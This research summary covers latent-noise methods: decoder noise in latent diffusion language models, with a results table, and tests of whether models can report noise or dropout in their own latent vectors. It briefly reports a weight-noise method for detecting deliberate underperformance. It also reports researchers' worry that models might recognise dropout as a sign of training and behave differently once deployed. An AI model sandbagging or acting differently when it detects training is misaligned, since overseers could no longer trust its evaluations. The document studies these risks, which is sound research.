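According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, methods for editing facts in a model, such as ROME and MEMIT, use causal tracing to choose which parts to change. The survey also warns that models often store information redundantly, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

Gaussian noise added to latent vectors during training can act as a regulariser, discouraging overfitting as dropout does. If the network then does better on new data without the noise, the noise helped it learn. Fornasiere and colleagues also mention a 2025 method by Tice and colleagues that adds noise to a model's weights to detect deliberate underperformance. If the model does better with the noise, this suggests that it was underperforming deliberately.

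**Training decoders.** Latent diffusion language models generate latent vectors, which a decoder turns into tokens. In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) train the encoder, diffusion model and decoder together, adding extra Gaussian noise to the decoder's input. The noise prepares the decoder for the diffusion model's mistakes and keeps the latent coordinates from shrinking towards zero. It also makes reconstruction harder, which encourages the encoder to store useful information more efficiently.

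Researchers trained models with different amounts of noise and compared the generated texts using perplexity, Mauve and entropy. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model. Mauve measures how closely the generated texts, as a group, resemble real ones. Entropy measures the variety of tokens within a text.

| Decoder noise (σ) | Perplexity (lower is better) | Mauve (higher is better) | Entropy |
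|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 702.2 | 0.6 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 288.9 | 3.3 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 98.5 | 81.7 | 4.23 |
| 2 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 89.1 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 0.4 | 2.19 |
| Real texts | 25.7 | 100 | 4.27 |

Meshchaninov and colleagues chose σ = 3. Perplexity was best at σ = 4, but the low Mauve score and entropy there show that the model's texts had little variety.

The researchers trained a separate model for each noise level in the table and switched the decoder noise off when generating text, so the table doesn't show the results of a noise-robustness test. The encoder can also adapt to the noise by making its vectors larger. If the noise and the vectors both double in size, the SNR and the capacity stay the same. The diffusion model's training loss, which rises with the square of the vectors' length, limits this growth. The results therefore show which noise level to use in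 training, but converting them into bits requires the variance of each model's vectors.

The effect of the noise also depends on what the decoder has to reconstruct. At σ = 1, Mauve was 81.7 when the encoder learned from the squared error in reconstructing GPT-2's latent vectors, but 15.1 when it learned from errors in predicting the tokens. Meshchaninov and colleagues explain that, with noise, the token loss forces the vectors of different texts far apart, whereas the squared error lets those of similar texts stay close together, which gives the diffusion model a smoother space.

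Fornasiere and colleagues used Gaussian noise and dropout to test whether language models can report changes to their own latent vectors. In experiments that inject concepts, such as the one by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a model might name the concept only because the injected vector makes related words more likely. Gaussian noise and dropout avoid this problem because they have no meaning of their own.

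In the first test, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked the model which one. With strong enough noise, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. If both sentences are equally likely to be disturbed, the answers of a model that is always right convey 1 bit about which one was, and those of a model that is right 80% of the time convey at least 0.28 bits.

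In a second test, the models were given one sentence and asked whether it had a disturbance. When there was no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the upper limit for noise, most models answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time. They still mostly answered "no" to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise didn't simply make them agree with everything.

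Telling noise from dropout was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became steadily more accurate at identifying both as the disturbance grew. Qwen3-32B was biased towards answering "dropout", but when the options were "masking" and "jitter", it correctly identified strong noise as jitter 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern.

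Fornasiere and colleagues take these results as evidence that models can access and describe more of their internal state than earlier work had shown. They worry that a model might learn to recognise dropout as a sign that it is in training, and behave differently when deployed.

Between the two limits in the experiment, the models could often locate the noise while still answering at least 95% of the simple questions correctly. An experimenter who ran a noise-robustness test and recorded only those answers would see a flat curve and might conclude that the later layers had filtered out the noise, even though enough of it got through for the models to report it.
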